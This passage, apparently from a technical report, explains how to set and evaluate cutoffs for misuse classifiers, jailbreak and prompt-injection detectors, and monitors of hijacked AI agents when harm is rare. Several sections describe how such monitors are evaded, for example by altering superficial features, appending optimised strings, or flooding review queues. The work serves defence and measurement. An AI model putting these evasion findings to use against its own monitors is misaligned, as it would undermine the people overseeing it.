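Operators who won't put a number on the harm of a miss can often say how many false alarms, misses or reviews they will tolerate, and any one of these limits is enough to set a cutoff. For example, a product manager may refuse to bother more than one benign user in a thousand, a review team may have time for 1,000 conversations a day, or a safety team may insist on catching 90% of attacks.

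| What the operator fixes | How to find the cutoff | Labelled examples needed | As harm gets rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Take a high quantile of benign scores | Benign | Recall stays the same, precision falls |
| Number of reviews, K | Flag the K highest scores | None | Recall barely changes, precision falls |
| Recall | Take a low quantile of harmful scores | Harmful | False positive rate stays the same, precision falls |

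### A limit on false alarms

To flag at most 5% of benign requests, the operator scores a sample of them, sorts the scores and sets the cutoff so that 5% of the scores lie above it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson rule, after a theory of hypothesis testing that limits one kind of error and then minimizes the other. The operator doesn't need harmful examples to set the cutoff, but does need them to measure its recall.

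The base rate doesn't affect the Neyman–Pearson cutoff either. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), when positives are twice as common as negatives, the cutoff that makes the fewest errors overall falls to 0.65 and flags 25.7% of negatives. The Neyman–Pearson cutoff stays at 1.65 and flags 5% of negatives at any base rate.

The table below applies the rule to the running example, in which 100 of a million daily requests are harmful. The last column gives the implied cost ratio, R, from the previous section.

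| Limit on false positive rate | Raw cutoff | Harmful requests caught per day | Benign requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 91 | 50,000 | 1 in 549 | 6,500 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75 | 10,000 | 1 in 134 | 840 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46 | 1,000 | 1 in 23 | 85 |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 39 | 500 | 1 in 14 | 46 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 24 | 100 | 1 in 5 | 13 |

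Published comparisons often limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, which on all of this traffic produces 50,000 false alarms a day. That is too many for people to review, and if the system refuses flagged requests instead, it refuses one benign request in 20. A limit of 0.05%, close to the refusal rate of the Anthropic safeguard mentioned in the first section, cuts the false alarms to 500 a day but lets through 61 of the 100 harmful requests.

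Recall in each row is the same at every base rate, so it can't collapse as it does under F1. Better detectors also catch more, which isn't guaranteed under MCC. With a 0.1% limit on the false alarm rate, recall is 2% when the means are one standard deviation apart, 14% for two, 46% for three and 82% for four.

The implied cost ratio changes with the base rate, as it did for the weights behind Google's probes. A 0.1% limit implies R = 85 when one request in 10,000 is harmful, but about 8,500 when one in a million is. At a base rate of 1%, it implies R = 0.84, so the operator is treating a false alarm as slightly worse than a miss. A limit is easier to state than a cost ratio, but it should still be converted into one as a check, because whoever chose 0.1% probably didn't have these ratios in mind.

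### Leaving a margin

Setting the cutoff at the 95th percentile of a benign sample does not guarantee that the actual false positive rate stays below 5%. If the sample happens to contain too few high-scoring requests, the cutoff will be too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and found that the actual rate exceeded the limit in about half of them, and that cross-validation did no better.

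Their remedy is to move the cutoff up to a higher-ranked score. If n benign scores are sorted from lowest to highest and the cutoff is the kth, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most

P(a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k).

The operator picks the smallest k for which this chance is acceptable, say 5%. With 1,000 benign scores and a 5% limit on false alarms, 38 scores may lie above the cutoff instead of 50. This margin matters more when the limit is tight. With 10,000 scores and a 0.1% limit, only four may lie above the cutoff instead of ten, so on average it produces just half of the permitted false alarms. In the running example, that lowers recall from 46% to about 39%. The calculation makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but it needs at least 59 of them for a 5% limit and about 3,000 for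 a 0.1% limit.

Harmful requests mislabelled as benign also make the cutoff too strict, because they tend to score at the top of the benign sample. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the cutoff. The loss of recall depends on how the share of wrong labels compares with the limit on false alarms. If 1% of the "benign" sample in the running example is really harmful, recall drops only from 91% to 90% with a 5% limit. With a 0.1% limit, it drops from 46% to 10%, because the mislabelled requests account for nearly all the false alarms the limit allows.

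The same comparison can save a lot of labelling. When harm is much rarer than the limit, the operator can treat all live traffic as the benign sample. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this raises the cutoff for a 0.1% limit only from 3.09 to 3.10.

### Equal F1, very different recall

Results for Iris Content Guard show that a lot can depend on choosing a limit instead of F1. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with seven open models on their own benchmark of 1,479 harmful requests and 1,716 safe ones. On requests, Iris Content Guard had an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model prompted with the same policy, had 88.5%. The researchers then gave each model the lowest cutoff that flagged no more than 5% of safe requests.

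| Model | F1 at default decision | Safe requests flagged by default | Harmful requests caught at the 5% limit | At a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

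DeepSeek's F1 and false positive count imply that, at its default cutoff, it catches about 1,291 harmful requests and wrongly flags 148 safe ones. To meet the 5% limit, it must flag at most 85 safe requests. Reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1 (see the first section), probably because the reasoning settles the answer before the model outputs its verdict. The 148 false alarms therefore have almost the same scores as most of the correct flags, so a cutoff that removes false alarms also removes correct flags. To avoid at least 63 false alarms, DeepSeek loses about 600 catches. Iris Content Guard must avoid more false alarms, at least 114, but loses only about 180 catches because its scores are more spread out.

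GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B has an F1 twelve points below DeepSeek's but catches far more harmful requests when false alarms are limited to 5% of safe requests. By default it already flags fewer than 5%, so its cutoff barely has to change. The comparison therefore partly depends on where each model's default cutoff falls. At a 10% limit, DeepSeek is almost level with Iris Content Guard. Reflection developed both Iris Content Guard and the benchmark, and its competitors might have compared better at other limits.

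Coarse scores cause the same problem in email filtering. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older language models for the probability that an email was phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With a 1% limit on false alarms, GPT-4o had no usable cutoff near the limit. One cutoff flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails and caught 89% of the bad ones, while the next flagged 0.1% and caught 56%. Recalibrating the scores can't help, because emails that had the same score before will still have the same score afterwards. Asking the model three times at a non-zero temperature and averaging the answers did help. It gave 105 different values, and a cutoff that flagged 0.5% of legitimate emails caught 73% of the bad ones.

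In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, many clean sessions tied at the highest possible score. Keeping wrongful blocks strictly under 1% would have required a cutoff above every score in the data, which would have blocked nothing. The benchmark allows cutoffs that exceed the limit in this case, and in two of three runs the block rate was 1.5% or more.

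### Which benign examples?

A false positive rate is the share of a particular set of benign requests that is flagged. Alfano and colleagues set the cutoffs for Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors sessions in which Reflection's model Beam works as an agent, so that it flagged at most 5% of benign sessions in their validation data. They chose whole sessions as the unit because one false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work. A limit per request can allow a much higher false positive rate per session. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one.

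They divided each session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a much larger language model that read the text of the conversation. The gap was much smaller when flagging any part of a harmful session counted as detecting it, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 92.6%. So at this limit the probe's advantage is mainly in locating harm, which matters if the system steers or blocks individual replies. The probe also flagged more of the benign chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%, mostly in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. On inspection, many of those chunks appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed.

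With a 1% limit, the probe clearly leads Kimi K3 on sessions too, at 80.2% against 64.9%. Part of the gap comes from ties in Kimi K3's whole-number scores. Its lowest cutoff within the limit flagged only 23 of the 3,846 benign validation sessions, when 38 were allowed.

With the cutoffs fixed at the 5% setting, the share of benign sessions that the probe flagged varied more than 30-fold between sources.

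| Source of benign sessions | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions by real users | 0.56% |
| Reflection's synthetic red-teaming campaign | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost nine points, but the pattern makes sense because ordinary coding rarely looks like an attack, while benign sessions from a red-teaming company often do. A cutoff meant to limit false alarms to 5% would give a rate of about 0.5% on a service used mostly for ordinary coding, and could give 10% or more on one for security professionals.

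Developers who set the cutoff on easy benign examples make the opposite mistake to those who use hard ones, and get more false alarms than their limit allows. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One jailbreak detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign user prompts, depending on which language model it was monitoring. Calibrating on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false positive rates, so sample size didn't explain the gap.

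Resetting the cutoffs on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2, over twelve types of attack, fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Easy benign examples had made the earlier cutoff too low, which inflated the detection rate. "Recall at a 5% false positive rate" therefore means little without a description of the benign examples. The benchmark for Iris Content Guard includes harmless requests from grey areas, so its 5% cutoff probably flags less than 5% of everyday requests.

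The statistical guarantees have the same restriction. *VoteAlign* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson rule to a detector of manipulated images and notes that calibrating on images from one source gives a guarantee only for that source. Bista and colleagues show that when the population changes, a limit of α becomes α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new populations. A shift of 0.01 raises a 5% limit to 6%, but it raises a 0.1% limit to 1.1%, eleven times the intended limit.

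### What a false-alarm limit leaves open

Meeting a limit on false alarms does not limit misses. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the limit at 1% on real prompts, none of the detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. They had found that the detectors ranked prompts well, and the best one placed an attack above a benign prompt 96% of the time.

Averages also hide whole types of attack that get through. At the 5% limit, MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.2% of the prompts in a family that appends an optimised string of text to a request. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of that family when it flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and all of it when it flagged 7.6%. An operator who chose a limit of 8% instead of 5% for Llama-2 would have stopped the whole family, but couldn't have learned this from benign scores alone. Hard limits have this weakness in general, because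 they give no weight to false alarms below the limit and rule out any above it, however many more attacks the classifier would catch if more false alarms were allowed.

With a single cutoff for all its categories and a 5% limit on false alarms, Iris Content Guard caught 88% of grooming requests but 61% of requests about chemical weapons. Few operators would want the lower recall for the more dangerous category. Separate cutoffs could reverse this, but the false alarms from each category add up. If no benign request were flagged in more than one of the 14 categories, a 5% limit on each would allow false alarms on up to 70% of benign requests, and keeping the total to 5% would leave an average of 0.36% per category.

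Alfano and colleagues checked what the probe would miss by replaying successful attacks on Beam that an automated attacker had found. At the 5% setting, the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could observe its decisions might do better.

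### A budget for reviews

When a human reviews every flag, the number of flags may be the main constraint. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day. A false positive rate of 1% means about 500 legitimate emails to review, and a rate of 1.5% means 750. That difference could go unnoticed on a test set, but it would give the team about 250 more emails to review each day.

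Flagging the K highest scores each day keeps the workload fixed. Reviewers can't wait until midnight to learn which requests those were, so in practice the operator sets the cutoff at the matching quantile of recent traffic. For 1,000 reviews out of a million requests, this is the 99.9th percentile. The rule works on raw scores and needs no labels. In the running example:

| Reviews per day | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests reviewed |
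|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 954 |
| 10,000 | 75 | 9,925 |

The first tenfold increase in staff catches 24 more harmful requests and the second catches 29, so the returns per reviewer fall quickly. They can also be uneven. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reports that its fraud detector had a recall of 26% at a review budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%.

With a fixed K, recall falls when either benign or harmful traffic surges. If benign traffic grows tenfold while harmful requests stay at 100 a day, the same 1,000 reviews catch 23 of them instead of 46. If harmful requests surge from 100 to 10,000 a day, 99% of the reviewed requests are harmful, but they make up only a tenth of all harmful requests. Under a 0.1% limit on false alarms, the queue would instead grow to about 5,600 and recall would stay at 46%. As with F1, an attacker can also use a flood of crude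 requests to get subtler ones through, because 1,000 requests that score near the maximum would fill the queue. A team with a review budget should therefore monitor the cutoff, because a sudden rise means that more requests are getting high scores, even though the number of reviews hasn't changed.

Reviewing the highest-scoring conversations first may not be the best use of reviewers' time, either. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should also depend on how much damage an error would do, whether a reviewer could still prevent it, and how long the review takes. A conversation that has certainly caused harm already may need review less urgently than one that will probably cause harm soon. In the paper's benchmark, this ordering performed similarly to ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another, but the advantage depended on assumptions about which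 types of error reviewers can act on.

### A floor under recall

For the most serious kinds of misuse, a team may prefer to limit misses and accept whatever false alarms follow. To catch at least 90% of harmful requests, it scores a sample of them and puts the cutoff where 10% lie below. The base rate again has no effect on the cutoff. In the running example:

| Recall floor | Raw cutoff | Benign requests flagged per million | Implied cost ratio |
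|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.72 | 42,900 | 5,200 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 87,700 | 15,400 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 250,000 | 119,000 |

A team might ask for both a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. When the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow normal curves of equal spread, a cutoff can meet both limits only if the means are at least 4.4 standard deviations apart. Setting both limits therefore tests whether the detector is good enough. For the detector in the running example, no cutoff meets both.

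A small sample calls for a margin here too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule that, for misses, amounts to choosing the highest cutoff at which

(misses in the sample + 1) / (harmful examples in the sample + 1) ≤ the limit on misses.

With 200 harmful examples and a limit of 10%, the rule allows up to 19 misses. The added 1 counts the next harmful request as a miss in advance. The proof requires the examples and the future requests to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

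The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, so it is weaker than the one from Tong and colleagues. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of polyps in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it must have been above 10% in many splits.

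A weak detector can meet a high recall floor only by flagging most benign cases. If the means in the running example were only one standard deviation apart, a 95% floor would flag 74% of benign traffic. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) reports an extreme case in the screening of DNA orders for dangerous proteins, which usually compares each order with known hazards. When Hasan withheld a whole family of toxins from the known hazards and limited misses to 5%, similarity scores did not separate that family from harmless proteins, and the cutoff dropped so low that it flagged every benign order.

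Adding two other signals, the judgments of five language models and the similarity of written descriptions, fixed this. The combined score missed no hazards in any of ten tests and raised a false alarm in only one. But each test had only 5 to 29 hazards, and the withheld families broke the assumption of exchangeability. Allowing for that, Hasan could certify only an upper limit of 24% to 49% on the expected miss rate, depending on the family. Certifying a limit of 0.1% under this rule would take at least 999 harmful examples, even with no misses and no shift.

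### Certified limits on missed attacks

All these rules need a score, but many language models used as judges return only "block" or "allow". Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, limit misses in this case by choosing among prompts instead of cutoffs. Their simpler procedure, CPS, has four steps:

1. Generate 20 candidate prompts for the judge, using training data only.
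2. Run each one on held-out attacks, count the misses and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate.
3. Discard every prompt whose bound is above the chosen limit.
4. Of the prompts that remain, use the one that lets through the most benign requests.

Among 20 prompts, a bad one could pass by luck. To keep the overall risk of certifying a bad prompt at 10%, each prompt has to pass a test that a bad one would pass at most 0.5% of the time. With a 10% limit on the miss rate and 200 held-out attacks, a single prompt chosen in advance could miss 14 attacks and still pass, but one of 20 candidates can miss only nine.

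No candidate passed in four of the twelve settings that Jawad and colleagues tried for prompt injection (attacks that slip instructions to a model). Their second procedure, CRISP, rewrites the prompts in response to the results and tries again. Unrestricted feedback would tailor the prompts to the held-out attacks and make the certificate worthless, so CRISP uses only coarse, limited information about performance on those attacks. It found a certifiable prompt in all twelve settings. The table gives its results on fresh test data with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The attacks in BIPIA are hidden in documents, and those in Deepset are direct.

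| Certified limit on misses | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: benign blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

The miss rate stayed within the limit every time, often by a wide margin. But when harm is rare, meeting the limit causes many false alarms. At the 10% limit, the judge blocks between 6% and 22% of benign inputs, which would be at least 60,000 a day on a million requests. The looser limits block fewer benign inputs, but a 30% limit on missed attacks is of little use if each one could be serious.

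The certificate also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the attack mix, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. This assumption fails more readily for misuse than for most applications, because people who get blocked try something else. If an attacker finds a phrasing that the judge misses and sends only that, the miss rate is 100%, even though the certificate was correct for the attacks it covered.

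They did measure one simple form of adaptation, in which the attacker can try up to 100 variations of each attack and succeeds if one gets through. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CRISP prompt certified at 10% missed no more than 7% of attacks on BIPIA even then. A prompt from GEPA, an optimiser that aims for the best average performance, missed 80%. A strict limit on misses seems to have added some robustness beyond what the certificate covers, although the prompt with that limit also blocked 42% of benign inputs.

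## Measuring base rates and errors when harm is rare

The running example gives the base rate and both score curves, but a real operator has to estimate them. Some rules for setting a cutoff depend on these estimates much more than others do. Suppose the operator believes that one request in 1,000 is harmful when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each rule catches, and how many of about a million benign ones it flags.

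| Rule | What the operator has to measure | Caught / false alarms with the right base rate | With a base rate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise F1 | Base rate, recall and false positive rate at every cutoff | 19 / 53 | 36 / 400 |
| Maximise MCC | The same | 13 / 19 | 31 / 240 |
| Cost ratio of 1,000 | Base rate and likelihood ratios | 77 / 11,700 | 93 / 66,800 |
| False positive rate of at most 0.1% | Scores of benign requests | 46 / 1,000 | No change |
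| Recall of at least 90% | Scores of harmful requests | 90 / 42,900 | No change |
| 1,000 reviews | Scores of live traffic | 46 / 954 | No change |

The mistake is worst under the cost rule, where it adds about 55,000 false alarms. Under F1 and MCC, it raises recall because it is an overestimate; an underestimate would lower recall. The last three rules set their cutoffs without the base rate, but the operator still needs it to predict how many flags will be correct.

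### How rare are harmful requests?

Companies that run AI services mostly publish counts of flags, refusals or banned accounts. These aren't base rates, because they include false alarms and leave out misses. But a flag rate can put an upper limit on the base rate, given a minimum share of harmful requests that the system catches, because it can't catch more than it flags. The Anthropic safeguard mentioned in the first section refused 0.05% of production queries. If it caught at least half of the harmful ones, at most 0.1% of queries were harmful. The true figure could be far lower, since some refusals were presumably wrong.

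Research papers don't supply real base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that have started following an attacker's instructions, typically planted in text the agent reads. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors at base rates of 1% to 10%, but these are assumptions too. The number of available examples set the lower end, and the researchers expect the real share of hijacked sessions to be small and unknown.

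A base rate also depends on the unit being counted, such as requests or users. Suppose the million requests in the running example come from 100,000 users who send ten each. If the 100 harmful requests come from 100 different users, 0.1% of users have sent something harmful, ten times the rate for requests. If they come from ten users who send only harmful requests, both rates are 0.01%. An operator who applies a published rate for users to a classifier that scores single requests could therefore make the tenfold mistake in the table.

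It is tempting to work back from the flag rate, g, to the base rate. Since g = πr + (1 − π)q, where r is recall and q the false positive rate,

π = (g − q) / (r − q).

In the running example with a cutoff of 2.5, g and q are both about 0.62% and differ by only 0.007 percentage points, so estimating the base rate requires an almost exact value of q. If the operator measures q on 10,000 benign requests, sampling error alone gives the estimated base rate an error of about 0.11 percentage points, more than ten times the base rate itself. Reducing that error to half the base rate would take over five million benign requests, all of them typical of live traffic.

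### Carrying probabilities to live traffic

Once the operator has a base rate, even an assumed one, converting a test-set probability is simple. The likelihood ratio stays the same and only the prior odds change, so

live odds = test odds × (live prior odds / test prior odds).

If half the requests in the test set are harmful but only 1 in 10,000 live requests is, the prior odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/9,999. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 on the test set. Dividing by 9,999 gives odds of about 0.0099 for a live request with the same score, or roughly a 1% chance that it is harmful.

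| Calibrated score on a half-harmful set | Odds | Probability at 1 in 1,000 | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 91% | 50% |

At the lower base rate, nearly all the useful differences in score lie between 0.99 and 1. If the classifier rounds its scores to two decimals, a score of 1.00 can correspond to any probability of harm from 2% up. Small calibration errors also matter more in this range. If 98% of the test requests scored 0.99 are harmful, rather than 99%, the odds are 49 instead of 99 and the live probability is about half as large. Checking a score of 0.999 directly would take thousands of test cases with scores near that value, because only one in a thousand should be benign.

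The conversion can also help estimate the base rate from unlabelled traffic. The operator guesses a rate, converts every score, takes the average probability as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle. This uses all the scores, so it loses less information than an estimate based on the flag rate. But even with both curves known exactly, the estimate from a million requests in the running example would have a standard error of about a third of the true rate. In practice the operator would also have to know the benign curve far into its upper tail, where there are few examples to fit it to.

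### Carrying precision to live traffic

Precision measured at one base rate doesn't carry over to another, but recall and the false positive rate may. *Prevalence Determines Precision* tested this with a detector that scans the price of a stock-index future for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements. Official calendars show which detections were real. The detector ran on three sets of candidate dates: the US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement; the first Friday of each month, where 82% were; and business days 6 to 16 of each month, where about 10% were.

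Precision averaged 95.5% on the first two sets but was 18.3% on the third (see the first section). Using that average to predict precision on the third set would have given a figure 422% too high, whereas Bayes' rule gave one only 3.3% too low.

The prediction from Bayes' rule was accurate partly because it used the third set's own base rate and recall, which the operator of a misuse classifier wouldn't know. Recall was about 66% there, compared with 90% on the Federal Reserve's calendar. Using the 90% instead would have given a prediction of about 23%, roughly a quarter too high but still far closer than 95.5%.

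The Federal Reserve's calendar could not have revealed the problem because it contained no false candidates, so precision there was 100% whatever the detector's false positive rate. That rate was about 36%, because the detector's formula compared a two-minute price move with the normal variation over one second. Any test made up almost entirely of positives would miss even an error this large.

Abbasi and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to hijacked agents. One of their detectors, a logistic regression based on which tools an agent called and how it used them, ranked a hijacked session above a normal one 88% of the time. They set its cutoff to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of normal ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about one in 13. At the running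 example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, with the same detection and false alarm rates, about one alert in 2,500 would be correct.

Another of their detectors, which reads the full text of a session, flagged none of the 825 normal sessions in the test. Its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that limit, its precision would be 77% if the base rate were 2%, but only about 2% if the base rate were 1 in 10,000. A test with no false alarms can therefore leave precision very uncertain when harm is rare.

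### Keeping every harmful example

When a test set contains too many harmful examples, the tester can simulate a low base rate by discarding some of them or by giving each one less weight. Discarding wastes the scarcest data. Abbasi and colleagues discarded harmful examples in an earlier version of their study, and the resulting uncertainty interval at a 2% base rate was about two and a half times as wide as the one from weighting.

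*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 cancerous ones. In each of 1,000 rounds of scoring, the organisers kept all the normal images but drew only about 230 cancerous ones and discarded the rest for that round, giving a ratio of 100 to 1. Several of the 11 teams ranked the images well, yet precision stayed low for most of them. Weighting would have produced the same ratio using all 3,232 cancerous images, probably with narrower intervals.

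Discarding benign examples does much less damage because there are so many of them. For simulations at a base rate of one in a million, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* needed 20 million negatives for 20 positives. The program generated only two million negatives and counted each one ten times. The 20 positives still limited how precisely a single simulation could measure recall.

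### When the correction fails

The odds correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and benign requests change, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, call a change in proportions label shift and distinguish it from concept shift, in which the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. They note that no reweighting of the old data can recover the new relationship. In their own comparisons of prediction methods, F1 at a fixed cutoff of 0.5 substantially overstated the gains from their method when the proportions differed between training and test data.

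Precision can change even when the base rate doesn't, because the mix of benign traffic can change. The logistic regression in the study of hijacked agents flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless ones designed to look like attacks. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all lookalikes. The overall figure of 7.6% comes from a test in which 27% of the harmless sessions were lookalikes, and real traffic may have a different share. An operator who knew the base rate exactly could therefore still be wrong about the precision by a factor of two or three.

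Unfamiliar tools had a larger effect. When the researchers hid all the tool names that the detectors had seen in training, the logistic regression's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for a neural network that had ranked sessions better rose from 4.5% to 74%. On recordings from a different benchmark, the logistic regression flagged 22.4% of normal sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so at any base rate, a flagged session was about as likely to be hijacked as any other session.

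Attackers can also change what harmful requests look like. When Abbasi and colleagues altered one superficial feature that attackers control, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the neural network's fell from 68% to zero. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still have worked. If the attacks would have worked, precision calculated from the old recall would be far too high.

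A jump in the false positive rate would be obvious from the number of flags on the first day, but a collapse in recall is hard to see that way. With the cutoff at 2.5, the classifier in the running example flags about 6,278 requests a day, 69 of them harmful. If attackers all evaded the classifier, the count would fall by 69, which is less than its ordinary day-to-day variation of about 79. A team that reviewed every flag would notice that the harmful ones had disappeared, but couldn't tell from the flags alone whether the attackers had stopped trying or were evading the classifier.

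Moving the cutoff until the flag rate returns to normal doesn't restore the detector's performance either. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from a field whose tools were new to the detectors. False alarms fell, but at a 2% base rate the neural network's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%, depending on the field. The number of alerts was manageable again, but the network still ranked the sessions badly.

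### How many labels it takes

Labelling a random sample of live traffic avoids these assumptions, but it requires many labels. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 requests contains one harmful request on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. If the sample contains exactly one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the estimated rate requires about 25 harmful requests, which means labelling about 250,000 requests. At one minute per request, that is about two years of full-time work.

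Flagged requests are much quicker to check. At a cutoff of 3.09, where the false positive rate is 0.1%, the running example flags 1,046 requests a day, of which 46 are harmful. Reviewing them all gives the day's precision directly and shows, without any assumption about recall, that at least 46 of the million requests were harmful.

Harmful requests among the other 999,000 are harder to count. Suppose the team checks 2,000 of them at random and finds nothing harmful. When a random sample of n requests contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true harmful share is about 3/n. Here that is 0.15%, or about 1,500 missed harmful requests. Recall could therefore be anything from 3% to 100%, and the base rate anything from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 650. The classifier actually missed 54 harmful requests, and the sample had only about one chance in ten of including any of them.

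Labelling more unflagged requests lowers the upper limit slowly. If the team labelled 30,000 and found no harmful ones, the limit would fall to about 100 misses. But a sample of that size would usually contain one or two of the 54 missed requests, which would raise the limit.

Teams can measure recall more easily on harmful requests they already have. With 200 examples, the standard error is three or four percentage points, but the estimate may be wrong for live traffic by far more than that because the examples may not be representative. Past incidents are often cases that an earlier classifier flagged, which tends to make recall look too high. Requests written by a red team (people hired to attack the system) may be cleverer than most real ones or may leave out a method that real attackers use.

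### Sampling by score

Harmful requests tend to score higher than benign ones, so the team can find more of the misses by focusing its labelling on requests just below the cutoff. It groups the traffic into bands by score and samples the higher bands more heavily. To correct for the uneven sampling, it weights each labelled request by the number of requests in its band divided by the number labelled in that band. The table shows one way to divide about 10,000 labels among the bands in the running example.

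| Raw score | Requests | Harmful | Requests labelled | Harmful ones found, on average | Requests each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 841,000 | 2 | 3,500 | 0.01 | 240 |
| 1 to 2 | 136,000 | 14 | 3,300 | 0.3 | 41 |
| 2 to 3.09 | 21,800 | 38 | 2,200 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Above 3.09 (flagged) | 1,046 | 46 | 1,046 | 46 | 1 |

The estimated number of misses then has a standard error of about 38. If the team used the same 9,000 labels on unflagged requests chosen at random, the standard error would be about 77, and halving it would take four times as many labels. Sampling by score is therefore well worth doing, although an estimate of 54 misses with a standard error of 38 is still rough.

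The saving relies on low-scoring requests being almost free of harm, which is partly what the team wants to check. If the team finds a single harmful request in the lowest band, the estimate rises by 240, more than four times the true number of misses. If it finds none, as it nearly always will, the band could still contain up to about 720 harmful requests. These would probably include requests from any new type of attack that the classifier doesn't recognise.

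A second classifier, built differently, could help choose the sample because it might give high scores to requests that the first one scores low. Every request must still have a known, nonzero chance of selection, because if the team never samples the lowest score band, weighting can't reveal what that band contains.

### When the labels are wrong

These counts assume that reviewers judge every request correctly. If they wrongly mark 1% of benign requests as harmful, they will report about 101 harmful requests in a random sample of 10,000 that contains only one, and the estimated base rate will be about a hundred times too high. Missing a tenth of the harmful requests would lower the estimate by only a tenth. False positives distort the estimate more because benign requests far outnumber harmful ones, which is also why a classifier's false positives reduce its precision so much.

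Labeling errors in the unflagged traffic also distort recall. At the same 1% error rate, nearly 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged requests would be wrongly counted as misses each day. Measured recall in the running example would drop from 46% to under 1%, and a team might lower its cutoff in response, even though the problem was mainly in its labels.

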